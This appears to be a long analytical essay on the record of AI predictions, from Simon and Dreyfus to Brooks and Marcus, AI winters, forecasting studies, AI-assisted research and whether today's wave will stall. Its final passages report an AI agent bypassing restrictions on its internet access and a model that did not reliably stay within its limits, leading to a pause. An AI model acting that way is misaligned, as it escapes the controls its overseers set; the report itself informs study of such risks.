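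The match experiment supports the same conclusion. With numb fingertips, the woman was slow and clumsy but still lit the match. However, she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice with touch. Brooks seems right that video alone won't produce human dexterity soon, but his argument is weaker against robots that also collect data from their own hands. He himself describes an MIT device that holds a touch-sensitive robot hand alongside a person's, so that the person's movements and the robot hand's touch readings are recorded together. Training the same model with and without such data would show how much touch helps.

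The gap in physical skill has narrowed. Robots can now stack blocks and cross rooms, tasks that machines of the 1970s failed at, and driverless cars carry passengers through city traffic. But no independent test has yet shown that a robot can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably make coffee.

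## How have past predictions of success and failure turned out?

Sergey Brin's and Elon Musk's forecasts about driverless cars belong to a long series of AI promises with deadlines. Herbert Simon made the four best-known ones in a 1957 talk. Dreyfus quoted them in 1965, along with one by Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved geometry theorems. The table adds a later prediction by Marvin Minsky and a recent one by Musk. Marcus (2025) quoted Musk's prediction in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* and predicted the opposite.

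| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | a computer will be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | 1967 | Missed; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957 | a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed; in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra |
| Simon, 1957 | a computer will write music that critics credit with "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Missed; by the 1990s a program by David Cope wrote imitation Bach that some listeners took for the real thing |
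| Simon, 1957 | "most theories in psychology" will be programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Missed, though computer models of the mind are now common |
| Gelernter, 1960 | machines "will be proving interesting theorems in number theory" | 1963 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | researchers will largely have solved the problem of creating AI | within a generation, so about 1997 | Missed |
| Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be "smarter than any one human" | around the end of 2025 | Missed |

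In chess and mathematics, computers took about 40 years to do what Simon had expected within ten. He also misjudged what it would take, writing with colleagues in 1958 that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was necessary, whereas Deep Blue needed hundreds of special-purpose chips. The Robbins result only partly fits his wording, because people had posed the problem in the 1930s and the program just had to prove it.

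Gelernter's prediction followed a real success that others exaggerated. His program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, without drawing any extra lines. If AB and AC are the equal sides, triangle ABC matches its own mirror image ACB, so the angles at B and C are equal. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed this proof. Dreyfus found it attributed to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

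Sceptics could be too hopeful as well. In August 1957 the translation researcher Edwin Reifler promised a device within about two years that would read a whole page at a glance. Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions, quoted that one, then repeated someone else's estimate that a reliable print reader was five years away. None appeared in that time, and Ray Kurzweil's machine, which could read most typefaces, came out in 1976.

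### What Dreyfus thought digital computers could not do

Dreyfus argued that people avoid the combinatorial explosion through three abilities that digital computers lack. He called one of them fringe consciousness, the awareness of things outside the centre of attention, as when people notice a clock only because it has stopped. In a transcript published by Simon, a chess player first remarked that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus denied that the player had begun by checking every piece unconsciously. He reasoned that the player would have had no reason to switch to slow conscious checking if unconscious checking was quick and accurate, and that doing it consciously would hardly help if it was inadequate.

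People can also distinguish what is essential to a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned solutions to logic problems by ignoring minor changes, such as swapping two symbols, until it had an outline. But before the program ran, they had sorted the 12 permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that required insight.

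Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" may mean right against the speaker when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or a mile away when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. The listener interprets the phrase only as precisely as the situation requires.

He believed that a digital computer has to treat every item as definite, which makes ordinary situations unmanageable. Someone betting on a horse might need to know that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, or that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, and nobody could list all such facts in advance. Language raises a problem of circularity, because if the meaning of each word depends on the others, a program that must fix meanings exactly has no word to start with.

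From this he derived a forecast for four kinds of activity:

| Kind of activity | Examples | What he expected from digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | success |
| Simple formal | noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | success |
| Complex formal | chess, Go, harder mathematics | a little progress |
| Non-formal | ordinary language, riddles, recognising varied patterns | none |

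He wrote that "the boundary is near" and advised researchers to combine people with computers in the meantime. He correctly predicted that a chess player who could leave the calculation of moves to a machine would be formidable. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers.

### Papert's reply and the chess game

The angriest reply came from Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he accused Dreyfus of a "superhuman human fallacy". Dreyfus had concluded that a program that left out some of the facts about a horse race would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert objected that people also leave out facts and sometimes do worse than others, so if the argument showed that machines can't be intelligent, it would show the same about people.

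Papert also complained that Dreyfus considered only the most obvious method for each task, declared the task impossible if that method failed, and ignored quantities. For example, Dreyfus had explained the success of checkers programs by saying that they could explore every possibility as many as 20 moves ahead. With about seven legal moves in each position, that is 7²⁰, or 80 million billion, lines of play, which would have taken even Deep Blue more than 12 years to search. Papert thought that chess, with about 30 moves per position, differed from checkers only in degree. He saw no reason to judge all digital computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade.

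Papert denied that the field was stagnating. He compared it to aviation, where the engineers who solve the problems of supersonic flight could not build a whole aeroplane by themselves, so an outsider who counts only finished aeroplanes will mistake specialisation for a lack of progress. The comparison is fair, but it could be used to excuse any delay, and Papert's confidence looked misplaced when AI research stalled a few years later.

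In 1967 Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's chess program, Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game with Dreyfus's earlier remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested, correctly, that he had been describing the programs of 1965.

Papert thought this left Dreyfus with a dilemma. If Dreyfus dismissed Mac Hack because it was no champion, he was only denying that computers could outdo most people, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary competence were not deluded. If he accepted that it was significant, his method of finding the limits of what computers could do had failed within two years, and nobody had reason to trust it for language. Papert's argument doesn't depend on one game against one amateur, which is weak evidence of a program's strength, because Mac Hack was also playing creditably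 in tournaments.

### Do neural networks prove Dreyfus right?

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 2*, judge that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons, but pushed his predictions to extremes. He foresaw that the optimism of 1965 would fade, but not that researchers would find new methods for the problems he described. They add that people at the time had few grounds for believing him, because he was an outsider who contradicted the experts.

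They wrote before today's language models, which strengthen both sides of this verdict. Dreyfus was right that writing down facts and rules would not give computers ordinary language. The methods that worked are also closer to his description of people than the General Problem Solver was. But a transformer avoids the circle he described, because it weighs all the words against one another and doesn't have to settle one word's meaning before interpreting the next.

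But it runs on a digital computer, and Dreyfus had written that such abilities would require "non-digital automata". He was wrong on this point. He assumed that if a computer's steps are exact, whatever it represents must be exact too. Papert had pointed out that *x* can be a definite symbol and still leave open which number it stands for. Similarly, each weight in a network is a definite number, but many weights together can represent that "pen" probably means an enclosure but could mean something else.

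Dreyfus could have known about learning networks when he wrote his 1965 paper, because Rosenblatt had simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer seven years earlier. This weakens the defence that his real target was hand-written rules. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart viewed neural networks more favourably, but argued that a network would need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do. That claim has held up better than the one he made in 1965.

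### Sceptics who gave dates

Later sceptics were more willing to name a year. Lighthill looked 25 years ahead in 1972 and refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. Rodney Brooks published a long list of predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. In a later review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settles seven more predictions ahead of their dates and leaves 19 open.

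| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | no significant progress with ordinary language on digital computers | none given | Wrong |
| Lighthill, 1972 | AI will split into separate fields | 1997 | Largely right |
| Lighthill, 1972 | no broad learning systems with a large store of knowledge | 2000 | Right |
| Brooks, 2018 | a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | between 2023 and 2027 | Right by his own grading, with language models |
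| Brooks, 2018 | a conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repetition | in use by 2025 | Half right; he says he was too optimistic |
| Brooks, 2018 | driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | not before 2032 | Disputed |
| Brooks, 2018 | a robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | not before 2028 | Almost certainly right |
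| Marcus, 2025 | no AGI | end of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus, 2025 | no system solves more than four of ten listed tasks | end of 2025 | Right |

Lighthill's forecast was much more accurate than that of the scientists who wrote to him in 1972 that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He predicted that AI research would split into separate fields. Researchers in vision, speech and translation did split up during the AI winters, and neural networks brought them back together only after 2012. His reasoning was less reliable. He expected programs to succeed wherever they used detailed knowledge of their subject, but speech recognition improved when researchers stopped trying to encode such knowledge.

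Brooks grades his prediction of the "next big thing" generously. He got the date right, but he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and by his own account language models are deep networks with more layers. Many of his other predictions are that something will happen "not before" a certain year, so they remain correct if it never happens. Such a prediction is informative only if other people expected the thing sooner, as the makers of humanoid robots often did.

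The same problem affects Marcus's record. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. A separate evaluation, *2025 in AI predictions*, agrees with him about the ten tasks and allows that AI could perhaps do one of them, on reading comprehension. It marks as false two optimistic predictions, that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem that year and that a small company would achieve AGI. (The first came with a probability of 60 per cent, so one miss doesn't discredit it.)

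However, "no AGI this year" has been a safe prediction every year since 1956. Metaculus forecasters gave AGI in 2025 a 4 per cent chance, according to an October 2025 copy of the site's *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*, so by then Marcus was hardly in a minority in doubting it. A reader of the case study on Dreyfus similarly called him a stopped clock who would say "never" to anything not trivially possible.

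Marcus's claims about the technology itself are riskier and have been less accurate. He published an article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. In his predictions for 2026, he wrote that many would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. But Epoch's index of AI capabilities kept rising at about the same rate up to September 2026, though scale was not the only cause.

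### What the forecasting studies found

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that second finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

AI researchers' forecasts have been unstable too. AI Impacts surveyed researchers on when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In 2023, AI Impacts asked other researchers about automating every occupation instead, and their answer was 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

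Forecasts of specific AI results have recently tended to be too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists put the probability at 8.6 per cent and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) at 2.3 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress.

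There are exceptions. Some forecasters expected scores of around 90 per cent by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was about 80. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain the difference, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10 per cent. In a February 2026 audit, however, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. This makes faulty questions a more plausible explanation, and the forecasters may have misjudged the benchmark more than the models.

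*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. It describes AI automating AI research by 2027, and it expected a score of 85 per cent on the same software test by mid-2025, when the best models scored about 75. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that computing power mostly grew at the predicted pace, except perhaps for the largest training run. A comment on the project's blog gives its overall estimate, from February 2026, that progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, two years of the scenario would take just over three. The project was grading its own work, and the estimate still implies much faster change than most surveys do.

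### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tried to explain the repeated overconfidence in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She attributed it to four fallacies:

- People treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's tree-climber makes the same mistake.
- They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and that what is hard for people is hard for machines, contrary to what Moravec observed.
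- They name programs and tests after the abilities they hope for, which Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. If a program beats the human score on a test called General Language Understanding Evaluation, people will say that it understands language.
- They think of intelligence as something that happens only in the brain, and could therefore exist without a body.

Mitchell's first fallacy is to treat progress on narrow tasks as a first step towards general intelligence. Her examples were Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and GPT-3. Deep Blue and Watson led to little general ability, but GPT-3 is an exception, because its successors can do many more kinds of work than it could. Her fourth fallacy, that intelligence doesn't need a body, is harder to assess. Language models do a great deal without bodies, which counts against her view, but they are weakest at judging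 physical events and controlling robots, as she would expect.

### Do sceptics move the goalposts?

Enthusiasts reply that sceptics avoid being wrong by changing the question. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won its first game against Kasparov, he said he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't.

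He was right to change his mind, even though it looks like moving the goalposts. His original claim implied that a champion chess program would be good at other things, and Deep Blue wasn't. Critics may fairly call a test poor if a machine passes it without having the wider abilities it was supposed to indicate, but not merely because a machine has passed it. That objection was therefore better justified for Deep Blue than for recent language models, which have passed the Winograd test and can also summarise, translate and write programs.

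Brooks's prediction about taxis is harder to judge. Waymo seems to offer the service he did not expect before 2032, but he has a category, "hemming and hawing", for apparent achievements that depend on people behind the scenes. Waymo has remote staff and also pays people to shut doors that passengers have left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and so many cars requested human confirmation that some blocked the streets while they waited.

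The cars clearly need remote assistance, and Brooks says he always meant "driverless" to exclude it. But Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh refuse to let Dreyfus reinterpret his 1965 paper afterwards, and the same rule should apply to Brooks. In ordinary English, a taxi with nobody at the wheel is driverless, so his prediction seems to have failed.

A bet avoids some of these arguments because both sides agree on the terms in advance. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has bet Marcus that AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide. Brundage will give 20,000 dollars to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give 2,000 if he does. These odds favour Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or 91 per cent. In October 2025 forecasters on Metaculus put his chance at 14.5 per cent.

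The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Hardly anyone could do three of the others: write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, or make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus would win if AI failed those three, even if it did the other seven.

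## Do the earlier stalls make another one likely?

Many sceptics predict that the present wave of AI will stall because each earlier wave produced impressive results, led people to extrapolate from them, and then stalled. They are almost certainly right that it will stall eventually, because no method improves for ever. Whether the earlier stalls help predict the next few years depends on how many there have been and whether their causes still apply.

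### Counting the cases

AI has arguably stalled four times: machine translation by 1966, general symbolic programs and perceptrons by about 1973, expert systems by about 1987, and neural networks in the 1990s. These stalls are not fully independent and may have only two main causes. Translation programs and general symbolic programs lacked knowledge of the world, and researchers built expert systems to supply it by hand. All three stalled largely because people had to write down what the program needed to know. The neural networks of the 1990s stalled mainly because data and computing power were scarce.

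If we treat the two best-known stalls, of 1973 and 1987, as random events, we can estimate how often waves stall. The waves of 1955 to 1973, 1980 to 1987 and 2012 to 2026 total 39 years, or about one stall every 19.5 years. The chance of a stall in any five years of a wave is then 1 − e^(−5/19.5), or 23 per cent. With only two events, the 95 per cent interval for that chance runs from 3 to 60 per cent. Counting all four stalls and the years of their waves gives 28 per cent. A stall before 2031 is therefore possible, but these estimates don't make it more likely than not.

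### How cold were the winters?

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the 1970s should not be counted as an AI winter. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 in 1973, when Lighthill's report came out, to 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. Books also used the phrase "artificial intelligence" increasingly often throughout the 1970s.

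Haigh accepts that a few famous laboratories may have suffered. MIT and Stanford had received generous grants from DARPA (then called ARPA) without formal competition or promises of specific results. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred the agency from funding work with no direct military purpose. In Britain, according to Haigh, the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory. If Haigh is right, both cuts had causes besides the field's results.

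Membership figures can't show whether the research was going well, since a society can grow while its members' methods aren't improving. Haigh himself says that the methods of the time conspicuously failed to deliver what their inventors had promised. His evidence therefore rules out a general winter in the 1970s, but not the technical stall.

Haigh regards the AI winter of the late 1980s as real. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that Drew McDermott described it in advance at a 1984 conference panel. In McDermott's worst case, within five years the Strategic Computing Initiative and Japan's Fifth Generation project would fail, the start-ups would close, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the word "AI". He called this unlikely, but much of it happened. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak. In another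 Communications of the ACM column, Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999, though he found no sign that universities had stopped teaching the subject. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Haigh also compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that might not work in practice, and both led to start-ups with close ties to universities. Relational databases became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. Expert systems needed specialists to maintain them, and by 1989 Digital Equipment employed 59 technical staff for its own systems, which few companies could afford. The comparison shows a weakness in using earlier stalls to predict another, because excitement will always seem to lead to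 disappointment if we look only at technologies that disappointed.

### Do the old causes recur?

The present wave differs from the two best-known earlier ones in most of the respects that mattered:

| | Symbolic programs and perceptrons, 1955–73 | Expert systems, 1980s | Language models, 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical barrier | combinatorial explosion; limits of one trainable layer | brittleness; rules that were hard to maintain | unreliability on long tasks; weak learning from experience; steeply rising need for computation |
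| Cost of a new task | usually a new program | interviews with experts and new rules | often just a prompt; sometimes more training or a new harness |
| Source of funds | a few government agencies, mainly military | governments and companies | investors and the profits of large technology companies |
| Hardware | scarce, expensive general-purpose computers | ordinary computers and specialised Lisp machines | graphics processors and similar chips, made in huge numbers |
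| Paying use | very little | some valuable systems inside large companies | hundreds of millions of users and large revenues, but uncertain profits |

The second row matters most because the effort of adding knowledge by hand limited both earlier waves. Language models mostly avoid that effort, though not for every kind of work.

Senator emphasizes the difference in scale. He cites an estimate that corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, roughly 85 times the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion or so invested in expert systems in 1985. Lisp machine makers sold few machines, mainly to research laboratories, whereas today's chips come from some of the world's best-capitalised companies. He also cites a survey in which 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one function.

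Senator says a boom can end in disillusionment, realism or explosion. In disillusionment, funding dries up and researchers avoid the word "AI", as happened after the expert systems boom. In realism, which he considers the best outcome, people learn what the technology can do and use it as one component among others. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. His example is the internet, but these endings can overlap. Internet shares crashed in 2000, and the technology still went on to change daily life.

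Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar look for mathematical causes of the stalls and describe three kinds of barrier: a system may be unable to represent the right answer, finding it may take too much computation, or there may be too little data to guarantee that the system works on new cases. They say a family of methods is in a "winter regime" when at least two of these barriers limit it at once. For example, one-layer perceptrons couldn't represent exclusive-or. Adding two hidden units solves that problem, but Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights for such a small network fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time as the problem grows.

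The paper doesn't claim that theorems caused the winters. It treats such fragility as necessary for a collapse but not sufficient, which leaves room for economics and institutions. According to the paper, modern systems have escaped the winter regime, but its definition doesn't clearly support that. Training remains intractable in the worst case. By the paper's rule of thumb of 3,200 examples per weight, GPT-3 would have needed 560 trillion examples, but it trained on 300 billion words and word fragments. The comparison is loose because the rule was meant for simpler tasks, but two of the three barriers still seem to apply to GPT-3, even though it works. The paper explains why early methods were vulnerable, but we can't use it to determine whether today's are about to stall.

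### Brooks on steam

Rodney Brooks (2026) makes a milder version of the historical argument in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*. He points out that steam power transformed the world repeatedly for almost 200 years. Engines pumped water out of mines from 1712. More than 50 years later, a separate condenser made them efficient enough to power factories, and steamships were crossing oceans profitably by about 1838. The steam turbine of 1884 made large-scale electricity generation possible. But steam lost the competition to power cars and was unsuitable for aeroplanes. Around 1900 it stopped being the best answer to new problems, though most power stations still depend on it.

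Brooks expects neural networks and learning by reward to reach their limits as steam did, but he says nobody knows when. He concludes that researchers should work on successors now, because new technologies take decades to become useful. That is sensible advice even if current methods last another 50 years. The analogy is weak as a forecast, however, because steam kept advancing as engineers improved it, and the transformer and reward training have improved neural networks in a similar way. If AI follows steam, it could also stall and still be used everywhere, which is not what most people mean by another AI winter.

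### LeCun and Sutton on the wrong route

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, has called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. These systems would predict an abstract description of what happens next rather than every pixel.

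One of his arguments compares quantities of data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has taken in 115 trillion bytes, about as much as the text that trains a large language model. But bytes are a poor measure of what can be learnt, since what we see changes little from one second to the next. Children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason, so these abilities can't depend on that much visual data. The argument works better for physical skill, where language models have helped least.

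In his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen when it acts. He argued that without a goal in the world, the model gets no signal that it was wrong. This fairly describes training on text alone. Reward training gives models a goal, though a narrow one, so developers have moved some way towards his position while still using language models.

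If LeCun and Sutton are right, language models will continue to improve at mathematics and programming, but progress will stall on physical skill and on learning during use. These are among the widest remaining gaps, so their view fits the record reasonably well. It would be hard to defend if a language model with modest additions learnt a job over several months as well as a person does.

### Can AI keep its own progress going?

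AI companies have a different reason to expect further progress, which is that AI now helps to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, would be a major development in the history of technology. According to company figures reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool, and code output per person has risen eightfold. In September 2026 Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, although Anthropic's own models made those ratings.

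More code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think agents have so far reached only the low-hanging fruit.

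METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or 2,500 dollars. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to 10,000 dollars, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but research at the frontier is usually like that.

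Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such help would be enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computation to reach the same ability. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search.

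The model measures each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. If *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of improvement, *b* is their effect on AI capability, and *c* is the effect of capability on the rate of improvement, then progress accelerates by itself when

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

For example, if we invent the values *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, the total is 0.7. Each advance helps produce the next, but not enough to sustain the same percentage growth, so progress gradually slows. If *c* doubles to 1.6, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but he overlooked the case in which progress slows.

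Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point of capability on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived. At the recent rate of progress, about 14 points a year, a 9 per cent gain per point would multiply productivity by 3.3 in a year, while a 15 per cent gain would multiply it by 7.1. They also find signs that the gain per point has been increasing.

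The shortfall doesn't mean that AI is failing to speed up research. The condition concerns what would happen if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing, and both are still growing. Even if the condition were met, the acceleration could fade for lack of data, chips for experiments or human judgement about what to try. Two of the researchers, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimate is better read as a reason to doubt that progress could continue without growing investment than as a prediction that progress will slow.

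### A stall, a crash or a pause

A financial correction or a deliberate slowdown could also look like the end of the present wave, even without a technical stall. In a financial correction, investors withdraw money, though the systems may still be improving. In a deliberate slowdown, companies or governments hold back systems they could build or release. People who argue from history usually don't distinguish technical stalls from financial corrections, and they don't consider deliberate slowdowns.

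AI showed no sign of a general technical stall in late 2026. Epoch's index had risen steadily up to September, and new models were still setting records on ARC-AGI-3 in December. A shortage of computing power, which contributed to the stall of the 1990s, is a more plausible threat than a sudden failure of the methods. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will make progress slow or plateau by 2030, but they also consider it plausible that progress will continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

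Chip sales had not yet slowed. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was 96.2 billion dollars, more than double the figure a year earlier. Power may become a tighter limit. In September 2026 Epoch put the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, and the computation chips do per unit of energy grows 1.4-fold, the power required grows 3.2-fold a year. If a training run used all of that site's power in 2026, its 2029 successor would need about 31 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity demand of Great Britain. Developers can train for longer or use several sites, but growth at that rate probably can't last until 2030. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would then slow unless AI had become much more useful in research.

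The financial evidence is mixed. AI companies' revenues were growing very quickly. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion dollars by the end of July 2026. In September Axios put OpenAI's at nearly 70 billion, also from unnamed sources. But Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about 725 billion dollars on equipment and buildings in 2026. If these assets last five years on average, they cost 145 billion a year, excluding electricity and staff. That is more than the combined revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison is crude, because the four companies also use the equipment for advertising, ordinary cloud computing and other AI customers, but it does show that they are counting on much more growth.

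Customers have been slower to profit from AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Brooks estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, because businesses are slow to change how they work. If that is right, investors who expect a quick return could lose money even if the technology works.

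Haigh expects investors to be disappointed even if AI lives up to the hype. In Communications of the ACM, he recalls that European investors paid for far too many American railways in the nineteenth century, and that Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Cisco's sales and profits later grew, but it was no longer among the top 50. A crash of this kind seems more likely than a repeat of the 1970s or 1980s, and it could still affect the technology. This wave depends on a few very large companies, much as the first waves depended on a few government agencies. If those companies cut their spending together, developers would have less computing power for training and experiments.

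A deliberate slowdown has no real precedent in the earlier waves; nobody stopped work on expert systems, for example, because they were too capable. But in September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused training and some other uses of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The interruption seems to have been short, since the ARC Prize Foundation had results for GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

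On a chart of released models, a long voluntary pause in releases would look just like a technical stall. Outsiders could tell them apart only if companies let independent testers publish results for withheld models. The two can also overlap. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. A pause that began as a choice could last until somebody finds a better method for solving that problem.
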